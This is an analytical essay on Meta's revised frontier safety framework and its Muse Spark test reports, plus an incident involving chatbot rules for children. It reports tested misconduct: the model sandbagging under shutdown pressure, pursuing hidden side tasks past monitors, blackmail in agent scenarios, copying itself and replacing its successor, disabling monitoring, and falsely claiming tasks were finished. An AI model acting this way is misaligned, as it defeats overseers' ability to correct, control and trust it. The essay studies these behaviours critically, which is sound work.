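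Version 2 of the framework also applies to more models. The 2025 glossary defined frontier AI as models that exceed the most advanced ones, though the introduction also included models that match them. On the narrower reading, a company that trailed its rivals would never have had a frontier model to assess. Version 2 covers any new model likely to be more capable than Meta's existing ones in an area of catastrophic risk, and any model trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, however well it performs.

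Meta now promises that before it releases a model's weights, its testers will train the model further in the dangerous field to estimate the most it could do, a step missing from its published studies of Llama 3. They will also assume that attackers can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. This makes it hard to see how Meta could justify releasing the weights of a model at the high level, since its usual safeguards are refusals and filters.

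Meta also committed to publishing a preparedness report with each frontier release. The report must describe the tests, the safeguards and the reasons for the decision. It must also disclose unwanted behaviour that training has encouraged, such as scheming or reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. Meta may leave out trade secrets and has set no deadline beyond "a timely manner", but the required disclosures still go far beyond what it published for Llama 4. The first report was the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* followed, covering a version that reasons at greater length.

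When version 2 appeared, Meta had promised but not yet delivered two further documents. One is a model specification, a public description of how Meta intends its models to behave, including that they should accept being shut down and should not seek power by coercion. Meta says it will test models against the specification and publish the results. The other is a procedure for employees to report breaches of the framework, anonymously if they wish and with protection from retaliation.

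### How Meta tests for loss of control

The new section on loss of control assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually result if people lost control of an AI system, which LeCun would probably dispute. Meta makes this assumption because it does "not consider it realistic" to expect that such a system would always perform as intended. It therefore tests for the failure of two means of control that developers have today, evaluating a model before deployment and monitoring it afterwards, and doesn't try to list the disasters that might follow a loss of control.

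Evaluation could fail if AI speeds up its own development so much that testers cannot keep up, or if a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. Monitoring could fail if a model disables the monitor or learns to look compliant while doing something else.

Meta tests for these failures in two stages. The first, the capability checkpoint, uses fairly simple tasks to look for three abilities:

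- completing software engineering tasks, consistently and without help, that take a professional two hours or more
- deliberately scoring differently on important tests when testers set up the situation to elicit this
- carrying out a side task that conflicts with the main task while still doing the main task well

A model with none of these abilities counts as moderate risk or lower, and Meta requires no specific safeguards against loss of control for it. A model with any one of them moves to a second stage of harder, more realistic tasks. These test whether it can do the work of a senior research engineer at Meta, whether it can recognise a test, adjust its behaviour to please the testers and avoid detection, and whether it can get past a monitor while working on two tasks at once. If any result suggests a substantial contribution to a threat scenario, Meta analyses the model further to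 decide whether its risk is high or critical.

Testing ability before inclination is a sensible way to save effort, because a model that cannot evade a monitor isn't dangerous in that way, whatever its inclinations. But while Meta treats a model in the second stage as able to evade detection if testers cannot confidently rule this out, the description of the first stage has no such rule. A model that hid its abilities well enough at the checkpoint would therefore get the lowest rating and skip the tests designed to catch it. Meta writes elsewhere in the framework that it takes account of models that recognise tests, but doesn't explain how this would change a checkpoint result.

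In the second part of the research test, Meta will consider whether AI progress is accelerating substantially. It would infer this if models reached the top of new benchmarks within six months of their publication, in several fields and on at least two recent benchmarks in each. This signal is slower than the first because the pattern would become clear only after the acceleration had been under way for a while.

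Other threats have no thresholds yet. Meta lists a model copying itself out of the company's servers, a model acquiring money or computing power for its own purposes, and people gradually losing the skill to supervise AI. It says these need more research before it can test for them rigorously. The same part of the framework covers machines such as drone swarms, as well as nuclear and radiological weapons, for which Meta considers getting materials a bigger obstacle than getting information. So the second prediction holds only partly for the 2026 text, which includes loss of control but sets no threshold for a model that copies itself and escapes, perhaps the best-known example of that fear.

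Safeguards are the least developed part. Meta's plans include better detection, research on keeping models easy to monitor, and advance work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. Stelling and colleagues found in 2025 that companies typically offered open research directions instead of safeguards against loss of control, and Meta's list consists mostly of such directions.

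### What the numbers permit

Version 2 also adds numerical criteria, which the 2025 framework lacked. This is a real improvement because it makes it possible to say when Meta has failed its own test. But Meta gives no reasons for the figures it chose. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company should derive such limits from a model of the risk, so that it can show that meeting them keeps the risk below a stated level. Without that derivation, outsiders can only work out what each number would allow.

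**Hacking: 75% pass@10.** The simple cyber tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a single weakly defended machine or solve a security puzzle to find a hidden piece of text. Pass@10 is the probability that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰

A score of 75% therefore corresponds to a success rate of only about 13% per attempt, if all the challenges are equally hard. Meta rates a model moderate or lower if it scores below 75% in every category. If the model scores 75% or more in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high and holds back deployment until testers have tried it on realistic networks and software. Confirming the high rating might require, for example, that the model take over a simulated corporate network in one of ten attempts without triggering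 an alarm.

Counting ten attempts is better than counting one because attackers can retry, but they can also try more than ten times. A model that solves each challenge 5% of the time scores 40% on pass@10, well under the limit, yet would solve more than 99% of them given a hundred attempts. The limit may still be reasonable if models that fail a quarter of the easy puzzles have no chance against a defended network. Meta presents no evidence for this, and since exceeding the limit leads only to more testing, lowering it would add little burden.

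BioTIER is a set of requests for information that could help someone develop biological weapons. Meta wants any model above the moderate level to refuse these requests or answer them safely at least 80% of the time, or 40% when testers use known tricks to get around its safeguards. Meta calls these figures illustrative and says it may raise them where the risk is greater.

A model could therefore give unsafe answers to 60% of the requests under attack and still meet this criterion. Suppose a plan requires answers to ten such questions, and each attempt independently succeeds 60% of the time. Someone who asks each question once gets all ten answers only 0.6% of the time, but asking each up to five times raises that to about 90%. The criterion gives meaningful protection only if something else stops a persistent user, such as monitoring that closes the account. Meta does require other strong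 evidence that its safeguards withstand attack before it releases a high-risk model, but it doesn't explain how much of the protection should come from refusals and how much from other safeguards.

Meta's honesty criterion is a score of at least 40% on MASK, which measures whether a model lies under pressure. Testers first ask the model a question neutrally to find out what it believes. They then give it a reason to say something else, for instance by having it act as a company's publicist, and check whether it contradicts its own belief. Meta doesn't specify which MASK score it uses. If it means the usual one, the share of cases in which the model does not lie, a model could lie in up to 60% of cases and still meet the criterion.

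**The limit for misbehaviour by agents is 50% on a test called Agent Misalignment.** Meta does not define this test either, but the name matches a set of scenarios that Anthropic published in 2025. In a typical scenario, a model that manages a company's email learns that the company plans to replace it and finds material it could use to blackmail the executive responsible. If this is the same test, the score would be the share of runs in which the model does something harmful, and a model that did so in up to half of them would pass.

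One defence of the honesty and agent limits is that both tests push models hard towards misbehaviour, so the rates in everyday use should be much lower. Meta also treats the results as one part of a broader assessment and applies these limits only to models that have reached certain checkpoint abilities. But those are the models whose inclinations matter, because they can do long tasks alone or hide a malicious task behind an honest one. A 50% rate of harmful behaviour in such a model is hard to call acceptable, even in an artificial test.

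Meta published these limits together with its report on Muse Spark, so it could have known the model's scores when it chose them. There is no evidence that it fitted the limits to the model. Meta could have removed the doubt by publishing how it derived the limits or by setting them before testing.

### Approval, security and slow harms

As Chief AI Officer, Wang oversees all testing and safeguards for the models his division builds. The Director of Alignment and Risk, who reports to him, carries out the assessments and helps assign the risk level. One passage of the framework requires the Chief AI Officer's approval before deployment, while another lets either of them approve a model. Employees' reports of breaches go to these two people and Meta's internal governance staff, so Wang would be among those receiving a report that he had rushed a launch.

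Meta justifies the arrangement by pointing to several lines of defence. The governance staff periodically review how product teams manage risk, and the board oversees compliance. Meta also keeps some tests secret from the teams that train the models, so that those teams cannot train towards the answers. Naming an officer improves on the 2025 framework, under which an unnamed "leadership team" gave approval. An executive who controls the budget can also order a fix. But the framework gives nobody outside Wang's chain of command explicit power to stop a model. Stelling and colleagues point out that other high-risk industries use independent oversight to prevent commercial pressure from overriding safety, and that most AI companies lack it.

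Meta's security wording is weakest at the critical risk level, where the danger is greatest. There, Meta promises to prevent theft of the model's weights only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", while at the high level it attaches neither condition. Meta used this phrase in both the 2025 and 2026 versions without explaining it. The technical condition is easy to defend, because no company can guarantee that it will stop a determined government from stealing a file. But the commercial condition allows cost to excuse poor protection of a model that might help cause a catastrophe. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study which found that securing weights was the voluntary commitment on which AI companies had done least.

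Meta comes close to admitting the difficulty elsewhere in version 2. It writes that the security a critical model needs, including very limited access to the weights, is "functionally incompatible with continued active development", because developers have to work with the model. If so, "develop with mitigations" doesn't describe the measure well, because Meta would have to reduce the danger first or stop developing, as the 2025 version required.

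The four criteria, which Meta kept almost unchanged, also exclude some harms that arrive slowly. A catastrophe counts only if it is immediate or impossible to remedy. A gradual loss of control could still qualify, since people would by definition be unable to regain control. Gradual harms that people could partly reverse do not qualify, which probably leaves out mass unemployment and rising inequality, two of the dangers that LeCun took seriously. Meta excludes such harms because it wants risks that it can simulate and base decisions on. It calls the excluded harms serious and leaves them to "other safety and integrity processes". These probably include the company-wide risk reviews, most of which Meta planned in 2025 to automate.

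## Meta's own tests of Muse Spark in 2026

Muse Spark was the first model that Meta assessed under the revised framework. Meta launched it in a closed release inside the Meta AI assistant on 8 April 2026 but dated its report on the tests 28 April, so people had apparently been using the model for almost three weeks before Meta published the evidence for its safety. The report is still a large improvement on what Meta published about Llama 4. It gives scores for dozens of tests, most of them alongside rival models' scores, and includes several that reflect badly on Muse Spark.

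### What Meta tested and who approved it

The tests used three versions of the model:

- Muse Spark itself, which has had safety training but lacks the filters and standing instructions that surround it in Meta's products
- a "helpful-only" version without that training, which rarely refuses and so gives a better idea of what the model can do
- Meta AI, the finished product with its instructions, tools and filters, in a fast Instant mode and a slower Thinking mode

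Meta used the helpful-only version for the most sensitive weapons tasks and the product to measure refusals about weapons. The Llama 3 papers were often unclear about which version Meta had tested.

The main comparison models were OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Meta accessed all three through the application programming interfaces (APIs) offered to developers, which may lack filters that the rivals add to their own apps. Comparing them with the finished Meta AI product therefore somewhat favors Meta. Comparing them with the bare Muse Spark model can favor the rivals, because some checks behind their APIs stayed on.

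Wang and his Director of Alignment and Risk were the key decision-makers, as the framework provides. Legal, policy, risk and compliance staff reviewed the decision. Outside firms ran some of the tests, but Meta names no outsider among those who decided the risk levels. Before the launch, Meta gave early versions to a small share of users, after a preliminary assessment and with safeguards against weapons questions switched on.

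### Chemical and biological weapons

Meta rated Muse Spark's chemical and biological risk "high" before safeguards and "moderate or lower" after them. Meta based the first rating on tests of scientific skill and of specific obstacles that would normally stop an attacker.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well a model helps with practical laboratory problems, Muse Spark scored 49.7%, almost the same as GPT-5.4. Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's last open-weight flagship, released a year before Muse Spark, scored 26.1%, according to Meta's June report on a later version of Muse Spark.

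For the obstacles, Meta counted how many answers were at least "possibly enabling" for an attacker. The helpful-only version reached that level on 10 of 15 chemical tasks, 8 of 16 biological tasks and 12 of 13 tasks about carrying out an attack. An open-weights model from another developer, which Meta doesn't name, did about as well, with 8, 9 and 12 on the same tasks.

Meta's researchers argued in 2024 that Llama 3 was unlikely to add to the risk from models already available. The same argument would have worked for Muse Spark, since anyone could download a model with similar scores. Meta rated Muse Spark high anyway, as the new framework's stricter baseline requires. This is probably the report's clearest example of the new framework changing a judgment.

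Meta also shifted the burden of proof. In the Llama 3 study, it took the lack of a significant effect as evidence of low risk. For Muse Spark, it chose the high rating because it could not rule out a substantial contribution to an attack. This rule is sensible, but it makes the rating a precaution rather than a measurement of added danger. In all the capability tests it lists for this field, Meta examined the model alone and did not compare what people achieve with and without it.

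Meta also put off the full assessment of one area its framework covers, experts developing biological weapons with new capabilities. It thought Muse Spark might pose similar risks there, but left the assessment until a later deployment called for it because people could use the model only in Meta's own products. On the most relevant tasks, which involve specialised biological design software, Muse Spark averaged 46.2%, against 58.5% for GPT-5.4 and 59.5% for Gemini.

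### Refusals and the safeguards Meta keeps secret

The published evidence on Muse Spark with safeguards in place consists almost entirely of refusal rates. The table shows Meta's measurements of the share of hazardous requests that each system refused.

| Set of requests | Meta AI | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioTIER | 98.0% | 95.4% | 74.7% | 61.5% |
| Virology | 86.7% | 47.6% | 8.6% | 2.2% |
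| Human pathogens | 94.3% | 73.6% | 9.8% | 4.0% |
| Chemical weapons | 99.4% | 97.6% | 88.4% | 96.6% |

BioTIER contains 501 requests, so Meta AI failed to refuse about ten of them. Many of the virology questions have legitimate uses, so GPT-5.4 and Gemini may have low figures there because their developers chose to answer such questions to help researchers, not because their safeguards failed. Meta says it may later offer these researchers controlled access.

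Meta AI easily cleared the framework's illustrative criteria for BioTIER. Under five kinds of attack, it still refused between 92.6% and 99.2% of the requests. But the testers applied the same five fixed templates to every request, whereas a determined person would read the refusal and try something else.

Meta did build an automated attacker that adapts in this way, and ran it on 202 harmful requests of a more general kind. The attacks escalated in stages, from a plain request to conversations in which another language model kept changing its approach. By the last stage, they had succeeded with 52% of the requests to Meta AI in Thinking mode, compared with 31.7% for Claude, 37.6% for GPT-5.4 and 81.7% for Gemini. The rate was lower, at 44.6%, for Muse Spark without the product's instructions, because those instructions made it more willing to comply. Before Meta rewrote them, the attacks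 had succeeded with 63% of the requests to the product.

These attacks assumed API access, which the public didn't have in April, and didn't account for live monitoring. They also targeted other harms, so they don't show that half of all weapons requests would succeed. But Meta hadn't tried adaptive attacks on the weapons questions, and listed them for investigation. The 98.0% result is good evidence about people who ask directly or copy a known trick, but much weaker evidence about a skilled and patient attacker.

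Meta mentions ways to deter persistent misuse and a system that collects patterns in a user's activity over long periods. It withholds the details because publishing them would help people evade the safeguards. That is a fair reason, but refusals alone cannot stop a persistent user, so outsiders have to take Meta's word that these safeguards keep the residual risk moderate or lower. An auditor bound to confidentiality could have checked that claim without publishing anything useful to an attacker.

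### Cybersecurity

Meta rated the cyber risk moderate or lower even without safeguards, because Muse Spark was worse at hacking than its rivals. It scored about as well as they did on a multiple-choice test of security knowledge, with 89.8%, but did worse on practical tasks. On Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, it succeeded in 65.4% of attempts, compared with 93.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. On CyberGym, where a model has to write a file that crashes flawed software, it scored 43.5%, compared with Claude's 66.6%. Meta took Claude's figures from Anthropic's report, which covered only 37 of the 40 Cybench challenges.

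The Cybench score would not have justified the low rating by itself. The framework's first limit is 75% within ten attempts, and a model that succeeds in 65.4% of single attempts will probably exceed it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model always solves 60% of the challenges and has a 13.5% chance per attempt at each of the others:

one attempt: 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.135 = 65.4%

ten attempts: 0.60 + 0.40 × (1 − 0.865¹⁰) ≈ 91%

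A model over the limit must be tested on realistic networks, and the rating depended mainly on those results. Muse Spark failed all ten tests that required it to move through several connected machines. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 had solved five of eleven similar scenarios at least once. Muse Spark solved 70% of a set of isolated challenges from the security firm Irregular. It could do many of the individual steps of an attack but could not combine them into a complete one.

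Muse Spark was better at social engineering, the manipulation of people over a series of messages. In a test from Charlemagne Labs, it got a composite score of 57.3, the highest of the models compared. The others were all open-weights models, because the closed rivals refused nearly every request. The runner-up, Kimi K2.5, scored 54.0, but a technical limit cut off half of its replies, so it may have been as good as Muse Spark. Meta judged the difference too small to make fraud possible on a catastrophic scale, relying partly on an analysis by Charlemagne Labs.

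### Could the model hide its abilities?

Meta also rated the risk of loss of control as moderate or lower. Muse Spark fairly clearly could not speed up AI research beyond what testers can follow. It solved 42.9% of a set of software problems that take a person more than an hour, below Meta's reference level of about 50%. In 30 machine learning competitions, it reached medal standard 15.8% of the time, far below the 60% that would have concerned Meta. It had 24 hours for each competition but stopped after four hours on average.

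Sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test, is harder to rule out. A model might sandbag if a high score on a weapons test would lead its developer to restrict it. To succeed, it would have to recognise the test, choose to underperform, manage to do so and avoid notice. Meta looked for evidence on each step.

Muse Spark recognised 43% of safety tests when testers asked it outright whether a task was one. GPT-5.4 did about as well and Gemini more than twice as well. The testers then told Muse Spark to give false answers about biological weapons and answer everything else correctly. Its scores on the weapons tests fell by about 32 percentage points, while its general knowledge score fell by less than half a point. When the testers added that a monitor would read its reasoning and that it must hide its plan, the weapons scores fell by 37 points. A second model that read the transcripts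 caught 91% to 94% of the successful deceptions, with fewer than 5% false alarms.

The testers also removed the instruction and put Muse Spark under different levels of pressure to see what it would do unasked. Under the harshest pressure, they told it that they had terminated earlier versions for knowing too much and would shut it down if it exceeded the safe level. Its weapons scores then fell by 3.6 points on average. Across the pressure levels, the drop was statistically significant in two of the six tests. In its written reasoning, the model considered hiding what it knew in 15.2% of answers under the harshest pressure, compared with 2.2% under the mildest.

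Meta calls this emerging evidence of self-directed sandbagging but considers the risk contained. In Meta's usual weapons tests, the model's reasoning alluded to being tested in at most 2.1% of answers, and its scores were in line with those of comparable models. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found more sandbagging. Muse Spark underperformed at a rate of 32% when Apollo spelled out how a score would affect the model's deployment, without giving it any goal to protect.

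Meta ran its own sandbagging tests only on chemistry and biology. It had already rated Muse Spark high in those areas, so hidden ability could have changed the rating only by raising it to critical. Sandbagging would have done the most damage in hacking and AI research, where Meta based its low ratings entirely on low scores. Meta acknowledges the limited coverage. There is no sign that Muse Spark concealed hacking skill, but Meta didn't test for that.

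### Hidden side tasks

SHADE-Arena, a benchmark with 26 challenges, tests whether a model can escape monitoring by appearing to do its job while doing something forbidden. It gives the model an ordinary task and a secret side task while another model watches. Muse Spark completed 81.7% of the ordinary tasks when it had no side task and 49.2% when it had one. It often finished the side task and then submitted its work without returning to the ordinary task, which would look odd to a supervisor.

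Muse Spark completed both tasks in 36.2% of runs without a monitor, 8.8% with one, and less than 2% when the monitor could also read the model's reasoning. With a monitor, Claude Opus 4.6 completed both in 9.2% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 0.8%.

Muse Spark did well here, but Meta's threshold for concern is very high. Meta considers control effective if a model completes both its secret task and its cover task in fewer than 60% of runs with the monitor running, so a model that succeeded in half of them would still count as controlled. Meta describes the figure as indicative and doesn't let it decide the rating automatically.

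Results were more mixed on four stealth tests from Google DeepMind. In one, an email assistant tries to leak confidential information by working out which emails the monitor reads and using the others. Muse Spark succeeded in 62% of runs, well above the human baseline, but it did worse than people on the other three tests. Meta concluded that the model could not reliably act in secret. That is a reasonable reading of the four results together, though the ability to find gaps in a monitor's coverage would help a model evade monitoring in practice.

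### Harmful conduct and the 50% ceiling

Ability matters less if a model is never inclined to use it. The framework's two numerical limits on inclination apply to MASK, which tests honesty, and Agentic Misalignment, which tests for harmful conduct by agents.

| Test | Limit | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASK, honest answers | At least 40% | 89.1% | 90.3% | 83.4% | 44.1% |
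| Agentic Misalignment, harmful actions | At most 50% | 47.7% | 0% | 0% | 51.5% |

Muse Spark's honesty score is more than twice the minimum Meta requires. That minimum is so low that it is hardly a test, since Gemini would pass despite answering honestly less than half the time.

The Agentic Misalignment results are more troubling. Meta ran 234 versions of the scenario about an agent that manages a company's email, in which the model can protect itself or its goal only through blackmail, corporate espionage or an action that leads to someone's death. Almost half the time, Muse Spark recognised that an action was harmful and took it anyway. Two of its three rivals never did, so a developer could already train a model of this class to score zero.

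The result is also too close to the 50% limit to be a clear pass. Meta's 95% confidence interval runs from 42.8% to 52.5%, so the true rate could be above the limit. If each version of the scenario counted once, Muse Spark acted harmfully in about 112 of them, and six more would have put it over. When Meta discusses these inclinations, it says they "remain within acceptable thresholds" but doesn't give the figure there.

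Meta probably knew the result before it finalized the ceiling. The framework is dated 7 April, the day before the launch, and Meta says the tests informed the launch. Meta may have chosen 50% in an earlier draft, and a round number is weak evidence that it tailored the ceiling to the score, but a score just below the ceiling makes that suspicion harder to dismiss.

Meta's best defence is that Muse Spark could not act as such an agent in April. Meta AI could not send an email for its user, even if the user had connected an account. This supports releasing Muse Spark as a chatbot, but it does not support using 50% as a limit for more autonomous models.

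In Apollo's tests of similar conduct, Muse Spark concealed or misrepresented something in 8% of cases on average when it was given a goal but not pressed to succeed at all costs. The highest rate was 30%, for impossible programming tasks that it claimed to have finished. When strongly pressed to pursue its goal, it often copied itself to another server and replaced the model due to succeed it. It also switched off monitoring at rates that Meta calls significant. Apollo had made this easy, for example by telling the model where to find the monitor's settings, so the tests are weak evidence of whether it could do the same inside a real company. But they suggest that Muse Spark was not reliably willing to accept being shut down, which Meta says its models should be.

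### A model that recognises tests

Apollo also found that Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness, or recognition that it was being tested, of any model Apollo had seen. The model's reasoning often described a scenario as an "alignment test", sometimes mentioning Apollo by name, and gave the test as a reason for behaving well. Apollo warned that this made it hard to tell genuinely good behavior from behavior meant for the testers.

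Meta then had another model read Muse Spark's reasoning across Meta's own tests of behaviour. Some suspicion of being tested appeared in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks and 2.0% of samples from internal ones. (The detailed section gives 17.6% and 1.0%, without explaining the discrepancy.) The rate may be higher on public benchmarks because Muse Spark's training data included discussions of them, or because Meta's internal scenarios are more realistic.

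Meta then compared the samples in which the model voiced suspicion that it was being tested with those in which it didn't, and reports that awareness affected behaviour in only 3 of 20 evaluations. This makes the effect look rarer than it was, because the 20 include evaluations in which the model never voiced suspicion. Meta's detailed results cover nine tests. In four of them, the model voiced suspicion in 45 samples or fewer, and in two of those four, in only three samples. These numbers are too small to detect much. The other five tests each had at least 100 such samples. Three of those five showed a significant difference, and in all three the model did better when it voiced suspicion. When a question referred to a missing image, for example, the model invented an answer in 14% of the samples where it voiced suspicion and 32% of the others.

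The comparison doesn't prove that suspicion caused the better behaviour. Meta points out that some questions may both look like tests and be easier to get right. The visible effect on the overall scores is small. On AbstentionBench, which checks whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions, leaving out the 100 suspicious samples would lower the score only from about 59% to 57%.

Awareness that the model never puts into words is harder to deal with. In a separate test by Scale AI, in which Meta is an investor, Muse Spark chose harmful tools under pressure in 24.5% of scenarios. Its stated plans matched its actions only 55% of the time, and reading its reasoning failed to reveal a quarter of the cases of misconduct. Reasoning that leaves out this much about the model's actions may leave out just as much about what it has noticed.

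How much this matters depends on the test. The results for weapons refusals are fairly reliable, because Meta found no cases in those tests where the model said it suspected a test. Ability scores are affected only if the model also underperforms on purpose. Tests of honesty and misconduct are affected most, since a model that suspects a test has a reason to behave better than usual. The MASK score of 89.1% may therefore be too high. The Agentic Misalignment rate of 47.7% may be too low, which would put the real rate above Meta's ceiling. Meta's table of affected tests includes neither, so readers can't check the results for which the framework sets limits.

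### Why the ratings depend on a closed release

Meta tested Muse Spark on the assumption that users would never have access to its weights. It therefore did not test for malicious fine-tuning, in which someone retrains a model to remove its safeguards or add dangerous skills. The final rating of moderate or lower applies only to a closed release.

The social engineering test indicates roughly how much protection would be lost in an open release. Without the product's filters, Muse Spark complied with 68.8% of requests to manipulate someone. With them, Meta AI complied with at most 0.4%. Nearly all of this protection was on Meta's servers rather than in the weights. For severe cyberattacks, the model's own training provided more of the protection, and it complied with only 0.2% of direct requests even without filters. But an attacker with the weights can undo that kind of training.

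Meta also had commercial reasons to keep the model closed. The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes the company's turn to closed models as a response to falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Safety and profit were both reasons for the closed release in April, so it is poor evidence of which one Meta puts first.

### The reports on later versions

Meta published two more reports on Muse Spark by July. The first, dated 3 June, covers Muse Spark Contemplating, which has several copies of the model reason about a hard problem at greater length. Muse Spark 1.1 followed on 9 July, and outside developers could build it into agents through an API. A dash marks a score that Meta's summary tables leave out.

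| | Muse Spark | Contemplating | Muse Spark 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological risk before safeguards | High | High | High |
| Cyber risk before safeguards | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower | High |
| Loss-of-control risk | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |
| BioTIER refusals | 98.0% | 95.4% | 97.7% |
| Cybench | 65.4% | – | 92.9% |
| MASK, honest answers | 89.1% | 82.5% | 95.7% |
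| Agentic Misalignment, harmful actions | 47.7% | – | 1.1% |

After safeguards, Meta rated every risk of all three models moderate or lower.

The report on Contemplating covers much less. Meta ran only the tests that it expected longer reasoning to affect, and assumed that the model's practical hacking ability had not changed, mainly because the chat product gave it no tools for hacking. That argument is sound as long as the product still provides none. More reasoning did not make the model safer. Contemplating was better than the original at correcting laboratory protocols (93.7% against 87.3%), refused slightly less often, and was less honest under pressure. None of these results changed a rating.

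The API made Muse Spark 1.1 a more serious case. Several of Meta's reassurances in April had relied on the model being unable to act on its own, and now it could. Meta therefore based its assessment on the API. This time Meta could not rule out a high cyber risk before safeguards, although 1.1 was still far behind its rivals at carrying out complete attacks. On the test with several connected machines, it scored 0.5%, compared with 26.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. Meta gave the high rating well before the model could match its strongest competitors at hacking, which counts in the framework's favor.

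The model's own safeguards had also improved. On AgentDojo, prompt injections succeeded against Muse Spark 1.1 in 0.7% of cases, down from 11.9% for its predecessor. In Meta's general jailbreak test, the attack success rate fell from 25.2% to 0.5%. The April report had listed a rate of 44.6% for the older model on a test of the same name, so the method or conditions must have changed, and scores from different reports are not always comparable.

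The most striking change is the fall from 47.7% to 1.1% on Agentic Misalignment. Meta had said in April that it was working to reduce this behaviour before any release as an agent, so new training is the most likely explanation. Meta deserves credit for fixing the problem before it opened the API. But over the same period the model became much better at working out its surroundings. Its score rose from 29.3% to 55.1% on a test of finding and getting around hidden restrictions on the computer it runs on, and it passed two of the four stealth tests instead of one. A public benchmark is also easy to recognise, so the Agentic Misalignment score alone can't establish how much of the improvement would carry over to an unfamiliar situation that the model doesn't take for a test.

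### Muse Glimmer and the return to open weights

On 10 August 2026 Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer under a licence that lets anyone alter the model and use it commercially. Malicious fine-tuning is the obvious threat for such a release, but Meta had not tested for it in Muse Spark, a larger related model.

Meta trained Glimmer mainly on the outputs of the larger Muse Spark, according to Business Today's *Meta unveils Muse Glimmer, a lightweight AI model*. This technique, known as distillation, passes on part of a large model's ability to a small one. Glimmer's safety depends on how much of Muse Spark's knowledge of chemistry and biology it acquired, and how much a skilled person could bring out by further training.

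According to The Indian Express, Meta said it had evaluated Glimmer against its own framework's standards for open-weights models. Those standards require testers to retrain a model in the dangerous field before release, so if Meta followed them, it filled the gap left by the April report. The statement confirms that an assessment took place but gives no result that anyone can check. Meta may not have had to publish a full preparedness report. The framework requires one for frontier models, and a small model distilled from a larger one is probably less capable than what Meta already has and may fall below the limit on computing power.

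It is reasonable to argue that Glimmer adds little danger. Other developers had already released larger open models, and at least one of them matched Muse Spark on the tests of obstacles to an attack. Glimmer, with 30 billion parameters, is unlikely to do better. But this argument relies on comparing Glimmer with other AI models, the kind of baseline Meta had set aside when it rated Muse Spark.

The promised release of Muse Spark 1.2's weights would be much harder to defend. Its predecessor, 1.1, had reached the high level in two fields before safeguards, and many of those safeguards work only while Meta runs the model. Meta has committed to updating a preparedness report when a model moves from a closed to an open release. For 1.2, the update would have to show that the risk stays moderate after an attacker has removed the refusals and retrained the model. Meta did not set out to test this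 for the original in any of the three Muse Spark reports, and the reports on the first two versions expressly excluded it.

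## Incidents and harms in use

In its reports on Muse Spark, Meta predicts how the model will behave once people use it. Incidents can be used to check such predictions because they involve real users, real data and, in one case, another company's network. Each incident proves that a safeguard failed at least once but is poor evidence of how often safeguards fail.

The public learns only of failures that somebody discloses or leaks, and reporters found most of those described here in internal documents. Meta's apps have more than 3.6 billion users, so a fault that affects one conversation in a million will reach more people there than at a small company. The press also watches Meta more closely. Counting incidents would therefore be a bad way to rank AI labs. It is more useful to ask who caught each failure and what Meta did about it.

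### Chatbot rules for children

AI risk skeptics accept that harm to children is a real danger, so the first prediction implies that Meta would work on it. Meta did work on it, and by 2025 had an internal rulebook of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which defined acceptable behaviour for the Meta AI assistant and the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. Staff and contractors applied it when they built and trained these products. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

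In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" (carried by Global News as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*). In one example, a bot was allowed to admire the body of a shirtless eight-year-old, though the rules forbade describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. The rules also banned hate speech, with an exception that let Meta AI write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Meta AI could also invent a story about a living member of the British royal family, provided it added that the story was untrue.

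Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. After Reuters sent questions, the company removed the passages that permitted flirting and romantic role play with children. Spokesman Andy Stone called the passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said those policies already prohibited sexualised role play between adults and minors. He conceded that Meta had enforced the policies inconsistently. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters flagged, and it declined to share the new version.

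Stone's explanation is partly believable. Mistakes do get into documents that long, and the rulebook stated that permitted answers were not necessarily desirable. But the rulebook set a separate limit for children under 13, which suggests that somebody had considered what that limit should be, and several departments then approved the result. The Wall Street Journal had also already reported that Meta's chatbots flirted with teenagers, so the company had been warned.

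Evelyn Douek, who studies the regulation of online speech at Stanford, distinguished between a platform that lets users post troubling material and one that produces it. Meta had spent years writing rules for what users could post. It may have approached its own chatbot the same way, asking which replies to tolerate, when a better question is what an adult should say to a child. That would explain why experienced reviewers approved such examples, though nobody at Meta has confirmed it.

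The rulebook doesn't show how many children had conversations like this. It matters because people who use it to label answers for training have no reason to correct an answer it lists as acceptable.

Members of Congress reacted quickly. Senator Markey's office wrote to Meta, pointing out that the company supposedly bars children from its platforms, yet the standards repeatedly gave examples of chatbots talking to them. His office also objected that Meta had left the rules alone until the Reuters report made them public. Meta had actually removed the passages slightly before publication, when Reuters asked about them, but the correction still followed outside pressure. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Meta and several other companies to explain how they assess the effects of companion chatbots on children. In January 2026 Meta announced that it would suspend teenagers'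 access to its AI characters while it built a version with parental controls.

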